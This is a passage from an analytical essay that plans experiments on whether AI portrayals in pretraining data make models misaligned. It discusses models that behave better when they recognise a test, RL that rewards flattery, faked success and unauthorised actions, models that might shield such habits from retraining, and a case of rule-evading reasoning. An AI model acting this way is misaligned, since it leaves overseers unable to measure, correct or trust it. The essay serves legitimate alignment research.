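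If the early and late models still behave alike after long RL, the effect comes from what the documents say rather than when the model saw them, and researchers can safely add them late. If the early model keeps its advantage for longer, midtraining studies understate what full pretraining would do. The version with bad documents is more important to run, because timing may change the direction of the effect.

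The same control works with real text, which would help with claim (b). Researchers could take Tice's filtered base model and train it on the roughly 50 billion tokens that the blocklist removed from its training data. This would take about 1,800 H100-hours and cost a little over $3,000. The ordinary model was trained on the same documents, but they were scattered through its training. If the two models end up equally misaligned, adding the documents late is a fair substitute for including them throughout training, and a team could measure the effect of many kinds of portrayal by adding each to a copy of one filtered model. If they differ, only full pretraining runs can measure the effect that portrayals have in ordinary training.

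### Short post-training

Adding the short RL stage that Tice's models lacked would take little compute, but matching the share of training compute that a frontier lab uses for RL would take much more. If that share is half, each 6.9-billion-parameter model would need another 20,000 H100-hours.

It is hard to predict which way this shortcut misleads, because researchers disagree about what RL does to initially rare behaviours. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models from scratch, most with 1 or 4 billion parameters, then trained many of them with RL on mathematics. After about four passes through the RL data, the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell sharply, while its correct answers became more consistent. They conclude that RL mainly makes a model more confident in answers it could already produce.

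In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL amplified correct moves that the model already preferred, but on hard puzzles it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent.

If RL only amplifies existing habits, a model that starts with fewer bad ones has a lasting advantage, and portrayals could matter a great deal. If long RL can also bring out misconduct that a model almost never showed before, ordinary and filtered models may both learn to cheat, and the difference between them would shrink. Shen and colleagues found that models improve faster under RL in proportion to the number of tokens they were pretrained on. The same amount of RL may therefore change a frontier model more than a small one.

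Geodesic worries most about RL on long tasks, which it expects to reward habits such as flattering users, appearing to succeed, and taking unauthorised actions to finish a task. It also thinks these habits may be hard to remove, because an advanced model might protect them from further training. If so, researchers who rely on experiments with short post-training would attribute too much of a frontier model's misconduct to pretraining.

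Baines and colleagues used another shortcut for their RL tests. They trained a base model on the charter documents, then added the resulting parameter changes to the developer's finished chat model. This "grafting" gives the experimenters a professionally post-trained model without having to do the post-training themselves. But the documents' effect is added after post-training, so the method can't show whether post-training would have removed it.

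### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, which can hide a difference between arms. Suppose the ordinary model misbehaves in 12% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 2% when it does, and that it suspects a test in 60% of cases. Its measured rate is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 2, or 6%. If the filtered model misbehaves in 6% of cases and never suspects a test, its measured rate is also 6%. The experimenters would conclude that portrayals have no effect, although the ordinary model misbehaves twice as often as the filtered one when neither suspects a test.

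The example is plausible because much of a model's information about AI tests comes from writing about AI, which the filter removes. Filtering therefore changes both the behaviour the experimenters want to measure and the model's ability to hide it.

If larger models are better at recognizing tests, they may hide differences in alignment that small models show. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compared 15 models from 270 million to 70 billion parameters and argued that this awareness increases with size according to a power law. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, disputes this because the earlier study tested only one or two sizes from most model families.

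Manek tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2. The test used a probe, a simple measurement of a model's internal activity, to distinguish test prompts from real use. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. In the Qwen models, the score rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion, and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In the Gemma models, it fell with size, from 0.76 to 0.59.

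The probes also detected more than the models reported when asked. The smallest Llama model had the highest probe score, 0.87, but when Manek asked it directly whether a prompt was a test, it did no better than chance. Asking a model whether it suspects a test is therefore a poor way to rule out awareness.

None of Manek's models has more than 32 billion parameters, so the absence of a steady trend among them is weak evidence about frontier models. Larger models may also recognise tests differently. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) studied six models from 1 to about 14 billion parameters and found that the smaller ones relied on the prompt's format, while the larger ones often inferred from its content that they were being tested. Rewriting multiple-choice questions as ordinary emails might therefore hide the test from a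 small model but not from a large one.

Experimenters should measure test awareness in every arm and at every model size, using probes as well as questions. They can then compare the arms on the cases that a model does not seem to recognise as tests. They can also try to suppress awareness. Singh and Chaudhary removed signs of a test from the prompts and pushed the models' internal activity away from the pattern associated with being tested. On 200 prompts that strongly triggered awareness, combining the two methods changed the models' behaviour about 71% of the time, more than either did alone. If suppressing awareness widens the gap between the ordinary and filtered models, awareness had been hiding part of it.

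### Replicating the comparison across sizes

Researchers could run the same experiment at several sizes and forecast the result at a larger one, instead of running a single very large experiment. They would need at least four sizes, because a straight line fits any two points and a curve is hard to detect with only three.

Larger models need a larger training corpus. Qi and colleagues found that models with 1 and 4 billion parameters did about equally well in mathematics after training on 80 billion tokens each, but after 160 billion the larger model answered 35% of questions correctly and the smaller one 23%. If every size trained on the same 550 billion tokens, the largest models would be undertrained, and the experimenters might mistake the effects of undertraining for effects of size. They should therefore draw every corpus from the same source, in the same proportions, with about 80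 tokens per parameter, as in Tice's runs.

Because the effect of portrayals may depend on either their number or their share of the corpus, each size needs three arms:

- an ordinary corpus, which holds the share of portrayals constant across sizes;
- a thinned corpus, which keeps only as many portrayals as the smallest model's corpus contains;
- a corpus without portrayals.

Subtracting the third arm's misalignment rate from each of the other two arms' rates gives two gaps. If the effect depends on the documents' share of the corpus, and size has no effect of its own, the gap for the ordinary corpus will stay the same as models grow and the gap for the thinned corpus will shrink. If the effect depends on the number of documents, the gap for the thinned corpus will stay the same and the gap for the ordinary corpus will grow.

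At 20.7 billion parameters, the thinned arm keeps only 1 in 27 of its portrayals, or 3.7%. A filter that catches 95% of them is not good enough, because it lets 5% through. If no better filter is available, the thinned arms can match the 6.9-billion-parameter model's corpus instead.

The plan below spends most runs on the sizes where they are cheap.

| Parameters | Tokens | H100-hours per run | Arms | Runs per arm | Total H100-hours |
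|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 billion | 61 billion | 250 | 2 | 10 | 5,000 |
| 2.3 billion | 183 billion | 2,200 | 3 | 10 | 67,000 |
| 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 20,000 | 3 | 6 | 360,000 |
| 20.7 billion | 1.65 trillion | 180,000 | 3 | 3 | 1.6 million |
| 62 billion (held out) | 5 trillion | 1.6 million | 2 | 1 | 3.2 million |

The smallest size needs only two arms because its ordinary and thinned corpora are the same. The total is about 5.3 million H100-hours, or $9.3 million, slightly less than a single run with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens.

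Before training the 62-billion-parameter pair, the team fits a line to the gaps at the four smaller sizes,

gap(s) = a + b × log(s)

where s is the number of parameters, and publishes the gap that the line predicts for the held-out size. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points at every size, the line's prediction has a standard error of about 3.3 points. Combined with the 5.7-point standard deviation of the difference between two single runs, this gives a 95% prediction interval of about 13 points either way. A forecast of 14 points would only just conflict with a result of zero, so this test can expose a badly wrong forecast but not a slightly wrong one. With three pairs at the largest size, the interval narrows to about 9 points, at an extra cost of $11 million. The test would be sharper if the spread between runs shrinks with size, as Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggest.

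Extrapolation also fails if the effect appears only above some model size, as the 4-billion-parameter trading-ship model suggests it might. The team should run the two smallest sizes first. If they show no gap, it should shift the whole series to larger models instead of fitting a line through models too small to show the effect. It should also record each model's final pretraining loss, which measures its error in predicting text. Shen and colleagues found that this loss predicts performance after RL well, so plotting results against it may give a smoother curve than plotting them against parameter count.

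All sizes should get the same post-training, so it will make up a smaller fraction of the larger models' training. Repeating the 6.9- and 20.7-billion arms with post-training in proportion to pretraining would show whether this matters. Agentic tests will probably work only for the largest one or two sizes, so the forecast can cover multiple-choice questions and conversation but not agentic behavior, which people care about most.

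### Testbeds from pretraining to RL

Shen and colleagues' chess experiments suggest a way to study the whole pipeline with many runs. Their models have 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and the researchers control every game in the pretraining data. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematical text, they again found that more pretraining led to better results after RL.

Nobody has used such a testbed to study portrayals, but an experiment could label each player in the pretraining text as a human or an engine. In some games, a player labelled "engine" would make an illegal move and win. One arm would keep these games, and another would replace them with ordinary ones. All models would then go through RL on puzzles in which the checker occasionally accepts an illegal move. The experimenters would count illegal moves when the prompt calls the model an engine and when it calls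 the model a human.

By the same rule, training a model of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 5 H100-hours. With the compute used for one of Tice's runs, researchers could train almost 4,000 such models, enough to vary the dose, the timing, the amount of RL and the seed together. They could test, for example, whether early bad examples make bad conduct easier to train away.

Chess experiments can show which combinations of dose, timing and RL produce any lasting effect, and so which ones are worth testing in an expensive run with real text. But they can't show how strongly the web's portrayals of AI affect a model that talks, has learned what an AI is and may suspect it is being tested.

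### What only a frontier lab can run

Only the companies that build frontier models can run some of the necessary comparisons. Their RL tasks, graders and safety training are mostly secret, so an outside group can only imitate them. The companies could also build tests from real requests, because they have records of how people use their models.

The experiment would also cost a lab less than the earlier figures suggest, because the lab trains the ordinary model anyway and would only need to add one filtered run with the same post-training and RL. That would still be a single pair of models, and chance could account for a modest difference between them. To reduce this problem, the lab could train several filtered and ordinary copies of a smaller model from the same family and estimate how much results vary between runs.

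The lab could publish only the gap between the two models, the tests and the filter's error rate, which would reveal little about how it trains its products. For both sides of the dispute to trust the result, the lab would have to commit to publishing it before knowing what it was, and let outsiders test both models.

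## What each pattern of results would show

If a lab commits in advance to publishing its comparison, it can't hide an awkward result, but people can still interpret that result differently. The two sides should therefore also agree in advance what each pattern of results would mean for the three claims: (a) portrayals can change behaviour, (b) the web's portrayals cause a material share of finished models' misbehaviour, and (c) adding good portrayals is a useful remedy. In the table, "removal" means leaving AI portrayals out of pretraining.

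| Result | Bearing on the claims | What a reasonable opponent could still say | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal reduces misbehaviour, and the gap survives full post-training at every size | Supports (a) and (b), leaves (c) open | The filter removed something other than bad portrayals | Remove only negative portrayals, with a control that loses other text on the same subjects |
| Removal helps base models, but RL closes the gap | Supports (a), counts against (b) | RL hid the disposition, or the tests resemble the RL tasks | Test situations unlike the RL tasks, then retrain on harmless data and on bad examples |
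| Portrayals matter only at doses far above the natural one | Supports (a), counts against (b) | A famous story may work through its number of copies, not its share of the corpus | Test prompts that resemble well-known stories, and repeat in a larger corpus |
| Good and bad portrayals improve behaviour equally | Supports (a) only in its weakest form, counts against self-fulfilling misalignment, leaves (c) half true because any text about AI would do | The models learned to recognise tests | Add arms with neutral AI text and unrelated text, and probe for test awareness |
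| The effect of removal grows with size | Supports (a), and (b) if a forecast for a larger model comes true | Larger models also read more portrayals | Hold the number of portrayals fixed while size grows |
| The effect of removal shrinks with size | Supports (a), counts against (b) for frontier models | Larger models hide the difference better | Compare the arms on cases that the models do not recognise as tests |
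| No effect anywhere, within a preregistered margin | Refutes (b) for the sizes and tests covered, leaves (a) possible for concentrated text and (c) open | The filter leaked, or the behaviour is too rare for the tests to catch | Count what the filter missed, and watch for rare cheating during long RL |
| Removal makes finished models worse | Supports (a), refutes (b) | The filter also removed good portrayals and useful knowledge | Remove only negative portrayals |

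### Patterns that are easy to confuse

Identifying the third row's pattern, an effect only at very high doses, requires a model trained with no portrayals. Without one, the pattern could be confused with an effect that has already saturated at the natural dose, which would also produce a flat line above that dose.

Whether an effect "disappears after RL" can depend on when the RL stops. *It's Just a Small Weapon* describes models that first learned a constitution forbidding help with serious harm, and then went through RL that rewarded harmful answers to requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, these models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the model without the constitution. After 120 steps, the two rates were about the same. At the end of the RL, however, the constitution-trained models still reasoned that the rules did not apply before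 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the other model. The experiment tested deliberate training rather than web text, but it suggests that models' reasoning is worth reading even when their behavior matches.

The effect of portrayals could grow with model size on one test and shrink on another, so each side should predict a trend for each test. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that most earlier comparisons cover two to five sizes within one family, and in their results some effects grow with size and others shrink. In one family of vision models that it cites, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 72% to 95% between 7 and 72 billion parameters, while reliance on language shortcuts fell from 28% to 5%. An effect may also appear only in larger models. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, early training on documents about an intended persona improved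 constitution-following at both 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, but improved answers to questions about AI risk only at 3 billion.

Testing models of different sizes cannot settle one objection. A commenter on Turner's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* expected a superhuman AI to rediscover bad behaviour on its own, even if its makers had kept such behaviour out of its training data. On that view, portrayals matter at most for the first few generations of such systems. Turner answered that the worry is whether its training text makes an AI more likely to deceive, not whether it knows about deception. An effect that shrinks with model size would favour the commenter and one that grows would favour Turner, but both predictions are about models far larger than any in the experiment.

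The word "anywhere" in the no-effect row is also a problem. Suppose a team compares the arms at four sizes, on three tests, before and after post-training, for 24 comparisons. If portrayals have no effect and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one reaches the 5% significance level is 71%. If the team instead has to show equivalence in all 24, with an 80% chance of success in each, it will succeed less than 1% of the time. Results from the same models are correlated, which makes both figures less extreme, but either side could still get the conclusion it prefers by choosing its rule after seeing the results. The preregistration should name perhaps four comparisons that count. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence in all four, the team needs about a 95% chance in each.

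### Why transfer is the weak link

Most of the affordable evidence will come from small models, but the claim is about large ones. We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much this weakens the evidence. The odds that the claim is true after a result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05, or 16. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, recommend that researchers report this ratio when they present a design.

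Someone who gives claim (b) a 30% chance has odds of 3 to 7. A positive result multiplies those odds by 16, to about 6.9 to 1, which raises the belief to 87%. A null result multiplies the original odds by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, which lowers the belief to 8%.

That calculation assumes that the effect exists in small models exactly when it exists in frontier models. If the two match only 70% of the time, the results are weaker evidence. When the frontier effect is real, the small models also have it in 70% of cases, and the test detects it in 80% of those, which gives 56%. In the other 30% of cases, the test gives a false positive 5% of the time, which adds 1.5%, for a total of 57.5%. When the frontier effect is not real, the small models have the effect in 30% of cases and lack it in 70%, so the chance of a positive result is 24% plus 3.5%, or 27.5%. The ratio is now 57.5/27.5, or about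 2.1, and a positive result raises the belief in the frontier effect only to 47%. A null result lowers it only to 20%.

| How often small models match frontier models | Ratio for a positive result | Belief after a positive | Belief after a null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 87% | 8% |
| 90% | 5.8 | 71% | 12% |
| 80% | 3.3 | 58% | 16% |
| 70% | 2.1 | 47% | 20% |
| 50% | 1 | 30% | 30% |

More runs do not help much. By the usual formula, raising the power to 99% and cutting false positives to 1% takes about three times as many runs. At a 70% match, this raises the belief after a positive result from 47% to just under 50%. Even a perfect test of the small models would raise it only to 50%. Increasing the match to 80% with the original number of runs brings it to 58%.

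Drug developers face the same problem when they screen compounds in cells or animals before trying them in people. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) modelled this process and found that a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a screening test and the clinical outcome could offset a tenfold, or even a hundredfold, change in the number of compounds screened. The result applies to searches for rare successes rather than tests of one hypothesis, but it also suggests that here, money may be better spent on making a test more predictive than on running it more times.

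The 16 is also generous, because it takes into account only that the result was significant. Bayarri and colleagues show that a result that just reaches p = 0.05 is evidence of at most about 2.5 to 1. Evidence of that strength would raise a 30% belief to 51% with perfect transfer and to 38% with a 70% match.

Weak evidence also changes people's views little. If a sceptic gives the hypothesis a 10% chance and a believer gives it 60%, a positive result at a 70% match moves them to 19% and 76%. A perfect match would move them to 64% and 96%, so the sceptic would then think the hypothesis more likely true than false.

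Nobody knows the real match rate for portrayals of AI, and the 70% is only an illustration. The nearest evidence is about ability. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten selections of text and compared their prediction errors on six tests. The training sets generally ranked in much the same order for models of 57 million parameters as for models of 760 million, which took 175 times as much compute to train. When the smaller models used 370 times less compute, the agreement was poor on two of the six tests. The compute gap between Tice's models and the 70-billion-parameter run priced earlier is about 277 times, which is between those two ratios.

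The results from Khaddaj and colleagues are somewhat encouraging for people who work with small models. On some tests, the small models' errors tracked the large models' errors even though the small models were no more accurate than guessing, so a model that is bad at a task may still be a useful proxy. But their training sets differed entirely (one might be all Wikipedia), while portrayals of AI are a small part of a corpus. They also measured prediction error, without any post-training.

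Frontier labs could estimate the match rate from cases where they know how training data changed their large models. For example, transcripts from a research paper taught Claude to act as a deceptive AI. A team could collect such cases, repeat each in small models, and count how often the same change occurs. It would need a fair number of cases, since 14 matches out of 20 would be consistent with a true rate from about 46% to 88%.

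### Which experiments to run first, and when to stop

Information theory measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no question in bits, so experiments can be compared by how much uncertainty they remove per dollar. A 30% belief has 0.88 bits of uncertainty. On average, the test with 80% power removes 0.43 bits if it runs on frontier models and about 0.06 bits if it runs on small models with a 70% match. The frontier version is more than seven times as informative, but each run costs about 277 times as much ($9.7 million against $35,000), so the small version removes nearly 40 times as much uncertainty per dollar.

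A small experiment has this advantage only once, though. All small experiments share the same doubt about whether their results transfer to frontier models, so no number of repetitions can remove more than 0.10 of a bit of uncertainty. It makes sense to run cheap experiments on small models until chance is no longer the main worry, then pay for whatever makes the experiments match the frontier case more closely, and leave the frontier run until last.

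| Experiment | Approximate cost | Result that stops or redirects the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Count portrayals in an ordinary corpus and in the text the filter kept. Rewrite the test questions about human employees and give them to the released models | $1,000 | The filtered model improves just as much on the human questions: repair the filter or the test before training anything |
| Put the released ordinary and filtered models through long RL. Train a copy of the filtered model on the text the filter removed | Up to $75,000 | The restored text brings back the whole gap: use this cheap method for later arms in place of full pretraining |
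| Pretrain three new ordinary and three new filtered models, with the same post-training | $210,000 | No gap: skip the next experiment and go to larger models |
| Remove only negative portrayals, with a matched control, six runs per arm | $525,000 | Removing negative portrayals does no better than the control: stop, because bad portrayals are not the cause |
| Repeat at several sizes, smallest first | $126,000 for the two smallest sizes, $9.3 million for all | The gap after RL lies within the margin at every size: stop and reject (b) |
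| Pretrain one filtered frontier model beside the ordinary one | About $10 million, before RL | A large gap, or a clear absence of one: stop |

Dose experiments, which would cost a little over $1 million, should come after the fourth row, if they are run at all. They show how thorough a filter has to be, which matters little until someone has shown that negative portrayals cause harm that persists through post-training.

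Turner's rule of moving on only after a positive signal is too strict for pretraining experiments on small models. After a null result at a 70% match, someone who initially gave the hypothesis a 30% chance would still give it 20%, and the right response may be to test a larger model. The rule is sound when the null result concerns the cause itself, as when the matched control does as well as the filter, unless there is reason to think large models respond to different text.

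Repeated significance tests also produce extra false positives when the results so far determine what the teams do next. Bayarri and colleagues show that a Bayes factor, the ratio of how well the two hypotheses predicted the observed data, avoids this problem because the effect of the stopping rule cancels out. The teams can publish the factor after each experiment and let readers apply it to their own starting odds. They still have to state beforehand how large an effect each hypothesis predicts, since the factor depends on it.

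### What a developer can decide without the answer

The sequence should also stop when no likely result would change what anyone does. For a company deciding whether to add good portrayals, that point may already have come. Suppose a finished model misbehaves in 10 cases out of 100, and adding good portrayals reduces this to 6. The improvement is the same whether the web's portrayals caused 2 of the original 10 cases or none. The company can measure the improvement on its own base model, with its own post-training and tests, without pretraining a second model.

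Anthropic has in effect done this. It has applied the methods from its document experiments to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and reports improvements. However, it has no systematic evidence of how the methods scale and has not measured what web portrayals of AI contribute. Geodesic Research says frontier labs now use its own methods as well.

At the rate Tice and colleagues paid, their 5.5 billion tokens of good documents cost under $3,000. But their models trained on these documents averaged 2 to 4 points lower on seven tests of ability. The version trained on them throughout scored 74% on an easy science test, down from 85%, while the versions given them late in training scored 83%. Some of this may be due to chance, or to diluting a corpus that its makers had tuned to several of those tests. Adding the documents late looks like the better choice for a company.

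The gain also depends on later training. In the trading-ship experiment, Baines and colleagues also tried fine-tuning data in which 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest fitted both. This weakened whichever motive the earlier documents had taught. A company whose reward signals conflict may therefore gain little from good documents, and would do better to fix the rewards first.

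Claim (b) matters much more for decisions about removal, but even if it is true, it might not justify large-scale filtering. Tice and colleagues consider filtering not worth the lost data once good documents are in the corpus. The commenter who expected superhuman systems to rediscover bad behaviour also wanted to use slightly superhuman ones to align their successors, and saw no way to do that without engaging directly with the ways AI systems fail.

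The case for one kind of filtering does not depend on (b). In Transformer, Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety and security, argues for removing discussions of security measures from training data. A misaligned model that has not read these discussions must work out for itself how to get around the measures, and is more likely to make a mistake that people catch. This holds whatever made the model misaligned.

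Even if (b) were proved, cleaning the data might not be the best response. The AI Futures Project compares a superintelligence whose conduct depends on odd details of its pretraining to a self-driving car whose destination depends on everything people have written. Asking people never to write about Death Valley would be a poor way to keep the car from going there. The group would rather have training methods that set a model's values regardless of what it has read. If the effects of stray text survived full post-training, that would be evidence that companies do not yet have such methods.
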